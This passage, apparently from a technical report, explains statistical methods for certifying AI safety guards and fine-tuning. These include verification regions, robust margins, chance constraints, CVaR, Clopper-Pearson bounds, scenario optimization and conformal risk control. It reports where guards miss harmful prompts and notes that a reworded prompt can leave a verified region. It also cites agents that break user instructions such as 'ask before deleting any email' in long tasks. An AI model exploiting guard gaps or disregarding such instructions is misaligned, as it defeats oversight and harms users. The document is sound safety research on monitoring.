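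The researchers trained three guards, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built the regions from 10,000 toxic prompts. They tried one large box for each guard and then several smaller ones around clusters of similar prompts. The proof failed in every configuration.

Some of the 10,000 prompts themselves had very low scores: 0.070 for BERT, 0.003 for Llama and 0.002 for GPT-2. The large box contains all the prompts used to build it, so a single missed prompt makes the proof fail. In that case the operator could have learned the same thing by checking the 10,000 scores for misses. A proof is more informative when every known prompt passes, because it then also covers the space between them.

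The paper also replaces the box with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful prompts, and calculates what share of the mixture lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. In a separate test on 100 harmful prompts, however, Llama caught all of them and BERT caught 86. Either the fitted distributions describe harmful prompts poorly or the test prompts were easier than the other 10,000.

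### The price of catching every known case

*Beyond Red-Teaming* tests each guard at a threshold that balances misses against false alarms and at a "pessimistic" threshold low enough to catch all 100 harmful prompts in the test set. For GPT-2, moving to the pessimistic threshold raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 0.85 to 1.00 but lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.585. Readers can calculate the number of each kind of error from the published precision and recall.

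| Guard | Threshold | Harmful prompts missed (of 100) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, balanced | 0.37 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 0.15 | 0 | 83 |
| BERT, balanced | 0.48 | 14 | 6 |
| BERT, pessimistic | 0.13 | 0 | 59 |
| Llama, both | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |

In the running example, a guard that blocked 83% of harmless drafts would stop about 81,000 of the 98,000. Llama achieves the same result while blocking almost no extra harmless prompts, because its scores separate harmful from harmless prompts so well that its balanced threshold already catches every harmful prompt in the test. A better estimator can therefore help more than a larger margin.

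The zero misses apply only to those 100 prompts. GPT-2's pessimistic threshold is 0.15, but one of the 10,000 construction prompts scored 0.002. Llama has the same problem. Its threshold is 0.80, but a known harmful prompt scored 0.003.

### Do the points in such a region belong to any texts?

Most points in a box are not the hidden state of any text. Each text has one hidden state, and a model with a fixed vocabulary and limited input length can read only finitely many texts, but a box contains infinitely many points. The worst-case corner almost certainly doesn't correspond to any text, so a failed proof may be a false alarm. Still, the known misses show that these guards have real gaps.

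*Beyond Red-Teaming* goes too far in stating that turning a failing point back into a prompt is fundamentally impossible, at least for points that came from a prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts almost always lead to different hidden states. They found no collisions in billions of tests on six language models, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from a model's activations.

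Those results concern GPT-type models, so they don't cover the BERT guard. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. Recovery can also require more information than the classification head uses. For instance, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the hidden states at every position in the text, while the head uses only the one at a single position. The results also don't help with a corner that no text produced.

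It would be more useful to know how many new harmful texts fall inside the region, because a successful proof covers only those. To measure this, the researchers built a box from 9,900 harmful prompts and tested it on another 100. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new harmful prompts, but it also contained many harmless ones, so a guard that flagged everything in the box would block those too. Llama's box contained only 23% of the new harmful prompts, so even a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%.

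This mismatch between geometry and meaning is a known problem in language model verification, which *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the "embedding gap". Sentences with similar meanings may lie far apart in a model's representation, and a verified region can contain sentences with different meanings. In the paper's experiments, regions built from rewordings with the same meaning matched the data better than purely geometric ones, but some errors remained.

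The proof covers only the guard's classification head and takes the hidden state as given. If an attacker rewords a harmful prompt so that its hidden state moves out of the box, the proof no longer applies to that prompt.

### Does a worst-case margin block nearly everything?

Critics of robust optimization object that a system prepared for every possible error will hardly ever act. This can be true of a guard. A draft is either harmful or harmless, so when a harmful one scores 0.002, the score is wrong by almost the full scale. Blocking that draft would require a threshold no higher than 0.002. GPT-2 already blocks 83% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.15, and it would block at least as many at 0.002.

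The usual reply is that the analyst chooses the size of the uncertainty set. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare this to designing a railway bridge, where engineers make the bars 30% to 50% thicker than their calculations require, to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. Enlarging the uncertainty set adds the same kind of margin, and an operator who finds the result too cautious can make the set smaller.

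This works well for moderate errors. Even a large margin may block few additional drafts when most drafts score close to zero. In the running example, 90,000 of the 100,000 drafts scored below 0.1. If the operator keeps the limit at 0.5 but adds a margin of 0.4, the check blocks another 3,300 drafts, 80 of them harmful. The residual risk falls from 0.21% to 0.13%, and 90% of drafts still reach users.

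The remaining 120 harmful drafts also score below 0.1 and are among the 90,000 that the check still releases. A wider margin does not catch a harmful draft that the guard confidently scores near zero, whereas thicker bars strengthen a bridge against many kinds of fault, including some that the engineers never considered. An operator who stops at 0.1 leaves those errors outside the uncertainty set and can learn how common they are only from labelled drafts.

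## What does it mean to allow a small probability of violation?

A worst-case margin has to cover every error in the uncertainty set, however rare. A *chance constraint* lets an output break the limit, but only with a small stated probability called the *risk level*. With t for the true probability of harm, L for the limit and α for the risk level, the requirement is:

P(t > L) ≤ α

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out a method for planning over time under uncertainty that allows a small probability of violation. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes the method as a compromise for cases where meeting a limit under every possible value of the uncertain quantities would cost too much or be impossible. In the paper's test problem, an investor divides one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets and wants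 the highest profit that can be guaranteed. In the worst case every risky asset loses money, so the best guarantee is to hold cash and earn nothing. If the investor accepts a 5% chance of falling short, the highest profit they can target rises to at least 6.9%.

### The margin for normally distributed errors

Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed that some problems with chance constraints can be rewritten as problems with no random quantities. For a check on a single harm score, the rewritten rule is that the estimated score must be below the limit by a fixed margin.

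Write the true value as t = s + e, where s is the harm score and e is the error. Suppose that e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the score. The draft breaks the limit when e is larger than L − s, and the probability of that is 1 − Φ((L − s)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The chance constraint then holds exactly when (L − s)/σ is at least z, or:

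s ≤ L − zσ

The margin is zσ. The table uses a limit of 0.10 and a standard deviation σ of 0.02. The last two columns give the true probability that a draft at the highest accepted score violates the limit when the operator has misjudged the errors.

| Risk level | z | Margin | Highest score accepted | If σ is really 0.03 | If large errors are more common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 13.6% | 3.3% |
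| 1% | 2.326 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 2.0% | 0.6% |

Cutting the risk level by a factor of 50 less than doubles the margin, but only because a normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. If σ is 50% larger than the operator thinks, violations at the 0.1% level are 20 times as common as that level allows.

The last column keeps σ at 0.02 but replaces the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The 5% margin is then slightly larger than it needs to be, while the 0.1% margin allows six times as many violations as intended. An operator who found that the formula worked at the 5% level would therefore have learned little about whether it works at the 0.1% level.

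The errors of real guards can be much further from normal than this. The harmful prompt in the previous section scored 0.002. If σ is 0.02, that error is about 50 standard deviations, which the formula treats as effectively impossible.

Jones, Tong and colleagues found a similar problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), where they estimated how likely individual prompts were to draw out dangerous chemical or biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The prediction was too low 72% of the time when they fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed sample values, and 34% of the time when they fitted only the ten largest. An operator who trusts only the mean and variance of the errors needs a wider margin, and can use an ambiguity set to calculate it.

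### Probability over what?

A vendor who promises "at most a 0.5% probability of violation" could be referring to repeated replies to one prompt, randomly selected prompts, or uncertainty about whether an existing reply is a violation.

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so one prompt can produce 199 safe replies and then a harmful one. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) sets a limit on the error rate for each prompt separately. The system generates replies to the prompt and has a verifier check each one, until it can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is above or below the limit. If the rate is below the limit, the system gives the user a newly generated reply; otherwise it abstains.

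The experiments dealt with factual errors and used a limit of 40%, far looser than any safety target. The results also don't match the printed method. Its formula requires at least 17 error-free replies to certify a 40% limit, but the reported average for easy questions is 9.3 replies.

The average violation rate over random prompts can differ from the rate for any one prompt. Suppose that 1,000 prompts have an average violation rate of 0.5%. Each might produce a harmful reply once in 200 attempts, or five might do so every time and the other 995 never. In the second case, anyone who finds one of the five prompts can get harmful replies at will. Jones and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of prompts whose own rate is above a threshold and the chance of at least one harmful reply across all prompts.

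Once a draft exists, its text is fixed, and a 5% probability of violation describes the operator's uncertainty about whether that draft breaks the limit. The operator can test that number only by collecting many drafts with similar scores and counting the violations. If one fault in the guard affects all those drafts, they may all break the limit, even though 5% was a reasonable belief about each one beforehand.

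### A good average with one bad group

An average over prompts can also hide a high violation rate for one group of users. Suppose that 95% of prompts are in English and have a violation rate of 0.2%, while the other 5% are in another language and have a rate of 6%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.49%, which meets a 0.5% limit even though speakers of the second language face a rate 12 times that limit.

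*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that a moderation classifier missed between 19% and 54% of hate speech, depending on the language.

It is also hard to guess which group will do worst. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial models on harmful prompts in ten languages. Of these, 22 failed most often in English, although earlier work had led the researchers to expect the most failures in languages with little training data. The non-reasoning versions of Grok gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of the English prompts and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the Bengali prompts explained very little of this gap.

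The obvious remedy is a separate chance constraint for each group. This requires labelled examples from every group, and it protects only the groups someone has listed.

### Several limits and many steps

A *single* chance constraint covers one limit, while a *joint* chance constraint requires all the limits to hold at once with a stated probability. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) studies the joint form.

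Suppose a guard scores 25 hazards, each with its own limit and a 0.5% risk of breaking it. The chance that a draft breaks at least one limit is 0.5% if the violations always occur together, 11.8% if they are independent, and 12.5% if no two ever occur together. To keep this joint risk at or below 0.5% however the violations are related, the operator can divide the allowance equally, as Nemirovski and Shapiro suggest, and give each hazard 0.02%. With normal errors and σ = 0.02, this raises each margin only from 0.052 to 0.071, but the margin then depends even more heavily on the shape of the extreme tail.

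The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that takes many steps. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 5% after 10 steps and 22% after 50. Keeping the chance at 0.5% for the whole 200-step task would require a risk of about 0.0025% per step. With a margin based on the normal distribution and the earlier limit of 0.10, the check could then accept scores only up to about 0.019.

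*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that risk can build up this way even when steps aren't independent. If every step carries a risk of at least ε whatever has happened in the task so far, the chance of a violation within n steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. The bound can fail if only the average risk per step is ε. For example, if 0.5% of tasks go wrong at every step and the rest never do, each step has an average risk of 0.5%, but only 0.5% of tasks ever contain a violation.

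A vendor's promise of "at most 0.5% per step" is ambiguous. If the limit holds after every safe history, the chance of at least one violation over 200 steps is at most 63%. If it holds only on average across tasks, the general bound is 200 × 0.5% = 100%, which is uninformative.

The risk per step can also grow as a task goes on. Shen and colleagues gave agents an instruction such as "ask before deleting any email", and later had the user resume the task without repeating the instruction. GPT-5.5 completed the task in breach of the instruction in 1.0% of cases after a short conversation and 12.4% after a long one, even though nobody was attacking the agent. Repeating the instruction in the long conversation brought the rate back to 1.0%. A per-step rate measured in short tests could therefore greatly underestimate the risk in long tasks.

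### Conditional value-at-risk

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its severity. If the harm limit is 0.10, a draft with a true value of 0.11 counts the same as one with 0.90. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compares chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, which includes the cost of corrections made once the uncertain values are known. It concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Ignoring severity is a real weakness, but that conclusion seems too harsh for output checks, because few operators could credibly estimate that cost for a harmful reply.

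*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account. At a risk level of 5%, it is the average over the worst 5% of cases. Suppose that two checks each release 100 drafts:

| | True values of the five worst drafts | Drafts over 0.10 | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 0.16, 0.11, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 | 2 | 0.096 |
| Check B | 0.90, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05 | 1 | 0.232 |

Both checks satisfy the chance constraint, and B has fewer violations. But only A keeps its CVaR below 0.10.

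Requiring the CVaR to be at or below the limit is a safe replacement for the chance constraint, because any check that meets the CVaR rule also meets it. For example, if the limit is 0.10 and the five worst of 100 drafts average 0.10 or less, those five can't all be above 0.10, so fewer than 5% of drafts break the limit.

The CVaR rule is also easier to optimize than the probability rule. Suppose one chatbot setting has a true value of 0.60 on medical prompts and 0.05 on legal prompts, and another has the reverse. Each topic makes up 4% of traffic, and all other prompts are harmless. Either setting breaks the limit on 4% of prompts, which a 5% risk level allows. If harm changes in proportion to the setting, a setting halfway between them has a value of 0.325 on both topics and breaks the limit on 8% of prompts, which is too many. The acceptable settings therefore have a gap between them,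 and a search that moves in small steps can get stuck on one side.

A constraint is *convex* if every blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, so there are no gaps between acceptable decisions. The CVaR rule is convex whenever harm is a convex function of the decision, as it is here, and it rejects all three settings.

Nemirovski and Shapiro explain where the rule comes from. Counting violations means giving each draft 0 if it is within the limit and 1 if it is over. They replace this sudden step with a ramp that starts at some width w below the limit, reaches 1 at the limit and keeps rising:

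ramp = max(0, 1 + (t − L)/w)

The ramp is never below the step, so its average is at least the share of violations. If that average is at most α, the chance constraint holds. For check A with w = 0.04, the four worst drafts get ramp values of 2.5, 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the rest get 0. The average over 100 drafts is 4.5%, within the 5% allowance. Choosing the most favourable width for each decision gives exactly the CVaR rule, and Nemirovski and Shapiro show that no other convex curve of this type gives a tighter bound.

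Safe replacements can be very cautious. For the investment problem, Nemirovski and Shapiro used an exponential curve, which is looser than the ramp but easier to compute. They allowed a 5% risk of falling short, but the resulting portfolio fell short in only about 0.2% of simulations, and its guaranteed profit was 5.9%. They raised the guaranteed profit to 6.9% by entering a risk level of 30% and confirming by simulation that the actual risk was still within 5%. This worked because they knew the distribution of returns and could simulate as many cases as they liked, whereas the operator of a guard would need labelled drafts.

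CVaR can also serve as a training objective for language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that maximizes the average reward over the worst share of responses instead of over all of them.

### Fine-tuning under a chance constraint

Fine-tuning a model can weaken its safety training, even if the new data are harmless. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to limit this damage. Entesari and Fazlyab take 5,000 prompts with safe replies and measure each reply's *degradation*, which is how far fine-tuning lowers its log-probability compared with a reference model. The constraint allows at most 5% of the examples to have a degradation above 0.1, which corresponds to a safe reply becoming about 10% less likely.

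The usual approach limits the average degradation, which guarantees little about individual cases. By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and has mean μ, the share of cases above a threshold τ is at most μ/τ. With a mean of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.1, up to half the examples could be over the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a limit on the mean can't guarantee a smaller share, because for any share below μ/τ there is a distribution that reaches it. In practice, a plain average guarantees even less. Degradation is negative for examples that improve, so many small improvements can cancel out a few severe failures.

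To get a constraint that training can follow, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count of violations with the same ramp, but fix its width at 0.1. Because the threshold is also 0.1, the ramp starts at zero degradation, and the constraint simplifies to:

average of max(degradation, 0) ≤ 0.005

By Markov's inequality, at most 0.005/0.1 = 5% of examples can then exceed the threshold. So the main experiments constrain an average, though a strict one in which improvements don't offset failures. With these settings, an example with a degradation of 0.01 gets the same weight in the correction as one with 0.5, although the paper presents its method as emphasizing examples near or above the threshold. A narrower ramp would concentrate the correction on the worst examples.

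The training step then works as follows. Let f be the fine-tuning loss, and let g be the average ramp minus 5%, so that the constraint holds when g is zero or less. Ordinary training moves the model's weights in the direction −∇f, which lowers the loss fastest. The method keeps this direction unless it would raise g too quickly. In that case it subtracts just enough of ∇g, the direction in which g rises fastest:

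direction = −∇f − λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (κg − ∇g·∇f) / ‖∇g‖²)

The constant κ controls how quickly g may approach zero. Entesari and Fazlyab set it to one divided by the learning rate, which lets a single step raise g all the way to zero. If g is −0.01 and the ordinary step would raise it by 0.03, the correction cancels 0.02 of the rise.

The guarantee that g stays at or below zero assumes exact values of g and its gradient, but each training step estimates them from a random batch of ten safety examples. If 10% of the examples were over the threshold, a batch of ten would contain none of them about 35% of the time. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that this noise can break the constraint, and suggest adding a buffer to g, which works like a margin. Even an exact result would cover only the 5,000 examples, and how well it extends to new prompts depends on the sample size.

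The experiments used two Qwen 3.5 models and Llama 3.1. Each model first had safety training, which produced the reference model, and then fine-tuning on data of which half consisted of harmful prompts with harmful replies. A moderation classifier judged replies to 700 other harmful prompts. These are the results when the task was school mathematics:

| | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
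|---|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged: original model | 43.0% | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| Replies flagged: reference model | 35.0% | 54.6% | 78.6% |
| Replies flagged: ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 68.1% | 89.4% |
| Replies flagged: constrained fine-tuning | 36.0% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics accuracy: ordinary fine-tuning | 63.3% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
| Mathematics accuracy: constrained fine-tuning | 26.7% | 32.5% | 26.8% |

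The constrained models' harm levels stayed close to those of their references, although the smaller Qwen model was less than half as accurate as with ordinary fine-tuning. On two easier tasks, classifying film reviews and news articles, harm also stayed near the reference level, and accuracy was at most about five points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

But a model that stays close to the reference is only about as safe as the reference. According to the classifier, safety training had made two of the three models more harmful, and the constraint preserved that added harm. The results for the worst replies are also weaker than the averages. For the larger Qwen model, the classifier's harm probability at the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 in the reference to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task. The tables don't report what share of the safety examples exceeded the degradation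 threshold, so readers can't tell whether the chance constraint held.

The method preserved less of the reference's safety when Entesari and Fazlyab started from a safer one. Another safety-training method had reduced the smaller Qwen model's share of flagged replies to 20.4%, but it rose to 34.7% after constrained fine-tuning on mathematics. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the probability of a stored safe reply doesn't fully capture the extra safety, and note that they hadn't adjusted their settings for the new reference.

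## How much labelled data does a guarantee need?

A chance constraint limits a probability that the operator can only estimate from labelled drafts, and a poor guard can look good in a small sample by luck. The usual precaution is to compare the target with an upper bound on the true rate instead of the rate measured in the sample. For a 95% upper bound, the method gives a value at or above the true rate in at least 95% of samples.

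### From a measured rate to an upper bound

The *Clopper–Pearson bound* is the highest miss rate at which a result this good would still occur in 5% of tests. If a guard misses k of n harmful drafts, the bound is the value of p that solves:

C(n,0)(1 − p)^n + C(n,1) p (1 − p)^(n−1) + … + C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

The left side is the probability of k or fewer misses when the true miss rate is p, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i drafts out of n.

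In the running example, the check meets its 0.5% target for residual risk as long as the true miss rate is below about 23.4%. The guard in each of these four tests has a true miss rate of exactly 10%.

| Misses | Harmful drafts tested | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Residual risk at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 28.3% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 30 | 23.9% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 40 | 21.4% | 0.46% |
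| 10 | 100 | 16.4% | 0.35% |

A guard with a true miss rate of 23.4% would miss two or fewer of 20 harmful drafts in 12% of tests, so the smallest test can't rule out that rate. With 100 harmful drafts, the same guard would miss ten or fewer in only about 0.05% of tests.

About 2% of drafts are harmful, so finding 40 harmful drafts in ordinary traffic means labelling about 2,000 drafts, and finding 100 means labelling about 5,000. Writing harmful prompts specially for the test is less work, but they may be easier or harder for the guard to judge than the ones users send.

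A common shortcut takes the measured rate and adds 1.645 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem. For two misses in 20, this gives 21.0%, and the guard passes a test that it fails under Clopper–Pearson. With no misses in 20, the standard error is zero and the "upper bound" is 0%. *Position* (2025) argues against using this shortcut for language-model evaluations with fewer than a few hundred examples. It found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the test data, also perform poorly. (They can't help when there are no misses, because every resample has none either.)

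*Position* also points out that evaluation questions are often related. Suppose the 100 harmful drafts are 20 drafts, each reworded five ways, and the guard gives all five versions the same verdict. Ten misses in 100 are then equivalent to two misses in 20, and the correct bound is 28% again.

### When the test finds no misses

With no misses, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Showing that a miss rate is at most 1% therefore takes 299 harmful drafts, all of them caught, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. A bound of 0.5% takes 598 drafts and a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. In each case, the number of drafts is roughly three divided by the bound.

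Showing with 95% confidence that a guard misses at most 1% of harmful drafts takes 299 labelled harmful drafts if the guard catches them all, and 473 if it misses one. Even a guard with a true miss rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of catching all 299.

The same rule applies to residual risk. If reviewers label 598 randomly chosen *released* drafts and find all of them harmless, the operator can be 95% confident that the residual risk is at most 0.5%. The operator doesn't need to know the harmful share or the false-alarm rate, both of which are assumed in the table above.

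The example check has a residual risk of 0.21%, well below the target, but it would pass this test only 28% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures. With 3,000 released drafts, the operator can accept up to eight harmful ones, and the example check then passes about 80% of the time. The operator has to choose the sample size beforehand, because labelling more drafts after each failure until the test passes would give a bad check many chances to succeed.

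### The scenario approach

These bounds apply to a guard whose settings are already fixed. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the *scenario approach* in the mid-2000s for designers who use the same sample to choose the settings. The designer draws N random cases, called scenarios, and picks the best design that satisfies the constraint in all of them. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a sufficient sample size:

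N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Here ε is the share of new cases in which the design may fail, β is the probability that the sample is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold, and d is the number of quantities the designer can adjust. The formula holds for any distribution of cases that the designer can sample from, provided the constraints are convex.

Suppose an operator raises the blocking threshold as far as possible while still blocking every harmful draft in a sample. The threshold is the only adjustable number (d = 1), so with ε = 1% and β = 5% the formula gives 800 drafts. The exact condition behind the formula, which Campi and colleagues also state, requires only 299. When d = 1, this condition is the same as the zero-failure rule, so the operator can choose the threshold and certify it on the same drafts without needing any extra ones.

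Checks with more adjustable numbers need more data. If the check blocks a draft when a weighted sum of 25 hazard scores reaches a fixed value, and the operator tunes all 25 weights, the formula requires 5,600 harmful drafts. Raising the confidence adds comparatively few drafts because β appears inside a logarithm. In one example, Campi and colleagues design a noise-cancelling controller with three adjustable numbers. They allow failure in 1% of cases and set β to one in ten billion, which requires 5,206 scenarios.

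In newer versions of the theory, the guarantee depends on how many scenarios determine the design. The blocking threshold is determined by only one, the harmful draft with the lowest score. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends this to properties that the designer ignored when choosing the design. For example, an operator might want to know how often new harmful drafts will score at least 0.1 above the threshold. The operator counts the drafts in the original sample that fall short of this, adds the one that set the threshold, and uses a formula to turn the total into a bound, without needing any new labels.

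Blocking every harmful draft in the sample is often impractical. One of the guards described earlier gave a known harmful prompt a score of 0.002, and a threshold that low would block nearly everything. The operator needs a way to leave out a few of the lowest-scoring harmful drafts and still have a guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* provides a guarantee by ranking. Suppose the operator accepts a risk level α of 5%, and reviewers grade the true harm of 99 randomly chosen drafts (the calibration set) from 0 to 1.

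1. For each draft, subtract the harm score from the reviewers' grade. A positive error means that the guard scored the draft too low.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With n = 99, that is the 95th.
4. Use this error as the margin. If it is 0.12 and the limit is 0.5, release only drafts that score below 0.38.

If a new draft comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it ranks above the 95th is 5 in 100, so the true grade exceeds the score plus 0.12 at most 5% of the time. This rule works for any distribution of errors, whereas the margins in the previous section assumed a normal one.

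The guarantee needs at least 19 calibration drafts for a risk level of 5% and at least 199 for a level of 0.5%. With fewer, step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only safe margin is infinite. The guarantee covers a draft picked at random, which is different from a draft that the check released because its score was low.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proved that this ranking is a scenario problem. The margin is the only adjustable number, and the designer discards the largest errors (here, the top four) before solving.

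### Conformal risk control

Conformal prediction counts each case as covered or not. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to losses that come in degrees, such as the share of a tumour that a scan-reading model fails to mark. The user has a setting λ, with higher values meaning more caution, and a loss that never exceeds a maximum B. The method chooses the smallest λ for which:

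(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term treats the next case as if it had the worst possible loss. If the rule holds even then, it holds whatever loss the next case has, and the expected loss on that case is at most α.

To bound the miss rate, the operator calibrates the check on harmful drafts, with a loss of 1 for each draft it releases and 0 for each draft it blocks. With 100 drafts and a target miss rate of 23.4%, the condition is (misses + 1)/101 ≤ 0.234, so the operator can raise the blocking threshold until the check misses 22 drafts.

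The proof requires that more caution never increases the loss on any case. Miss rates meet this condition, but residual risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If 1,000 released drafts include two harmful ones, and a stricter threshold blocks another 100 drafts that are all harmless, the residual risk rises from 0.20% to 0.22%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail by almost any amount when more caution can increase the loss. They fix this by replacing each loss with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one, which works well only if the increases are small.

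*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. First, if the loss only falls as caution increases, the method is stable, meaning roughly that one more case hardly changes its choice. Second, stability limits the risk. A method that is stable for some other reason can therefore have a similar guarantee.

### On average, or for this calibration set?

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss, which is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new drafts. An operator has only one calibration set, and if it contains unusually easy drafts, the threshold will be too loose for every later draft.

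O'Sullivan and colleagues give the exact distribution of the true miss rate when the scores have no ties. If the threshold leaves r misses among n harmful calibration drafts, the true miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r. Conformal risk control limits the average of this distribution, (r + 1)/(n + 1). To be 95% confident in one particular threshold, the operator has to limit the 95th percentile instead.

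| Rule for a miss rate of at most 23.4% | Misses allowed among 100 harmful drafts | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 23.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 22 | 22.8% | 42% |
| With 95% confidence, exact | 16 | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| With 95% confidence, simple formula | 10 | 10.9% | 0.05% |

Under the first rule, two operators in five would get a check whose true miss rate exceeds the target, and one in 20 would have a true miss rate above about 30%. The average is still correct because other operators end up well below the target. This may be acceptable for a vendor that calibrates thousands of separate guards, but an operator with a single chatbot should prefer the second rule. The formula in the last row, a version of which O'Sullivan and colleagues quote, is easier to calculate but wastes much of the data.

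More calibration data brings the two kinds of guarantee closer together. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of polyp area missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. With 4,000 calibration images in an object-recognition task, the standard deviation was 0.52 points. Some of the spread in both tests comes from the limited number of test images.

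The beta distribution requires one score per draft. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026) studies cases with several scores, where the number of drafts that determine the boundary is random. In those cases, it is generally wrong to put the observed number into the formula, so an operator with 25 separate hazard thresholds can't simply reuse the table.

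### The least share of drafts that a check must refuse

No amount of data helps if the chatbot produces too many harmful drafts for the operator's target and the check refuses too few of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. If the average loss before any check is μ, the target for released outputs is α and the largest possible loss is M, the system must refuse at least this share of outputs:

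(μ − α)/(M − α)

In the running example, this is (0.02 − 0.005)/(1 − 0.005), or about 1.5%. A perfect guard would reach that figure by blocking 1,508 of the 2,000 harmful drafts and nothing else. The example guard blocks 6.7% of drafts, mostly because of false alarms and partly because it catches more harmful drafts than the target requires.

Kotte identifies two gaps that can push the minimum above this floor. The first comes from imperfect ranking. If harmless drafts score higher than harmful ones, the check has to block those harmless drafts too, and only a better score can reduce this gap. The second arises when losses come in degrees. Suppose one reply in 100 has a loss of 1, the rest have a loss of 0.2, and the target is 0.1. The floor is 12%, but the system must refuse everything because no reply has a loss below 0.2. The second gap is zero when harm is yes-or-no, as in the running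 example.

Kotte certifies the error rate among released outputs without requiring that losses only fall as the threshold gets stricter. It tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure. Each test uses an upper bound on the error rate, and when harm is rare, the choice of bound strongly affects how much data is needed. The table shows how many released drafts, all harmless, are needed to certify a residual risk of 0.5% with 90% confidence, the level Kotte uses.

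| Bound | Harmless released drafts needed |
|---|---|
| Zero-failure rule | 460 |
| Betting | at least 920 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1,400 |
| Hoeffding | 59,900 |

Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest variance a loss between 0 and 1 could have, although rare events vary much less. Bernstein's bound uses the measured variance instead. The betting method starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each draft that the risk is below the target. If the risk is at or above the target, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most 10%. Reaching ten units therefore certifies, with 90% confidence, that the risk is below the target. The zero-failure rule needs the fewest drafts but works only for yes-or-no losses.

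Kotte tested the Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting methods on 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using six open-weight models. The tasks were extracting names and data fields, answering questions and classifying text, so the errors were wrong answers, not harm. At targets of 20% error or less, Hoeffding certified 51 combinations, Bernstein 72 and betting 80. None of these exceeded its target on the test data, and only one certified combination did when Kotte repeated the experiment with five random splits. But even the best method certified only 11% of the combinations, mainly because the models made too many errors. On one set of questions they were wrong 80% of the time, so meeting a 10% target would have meant refusing at least 78% of answers.

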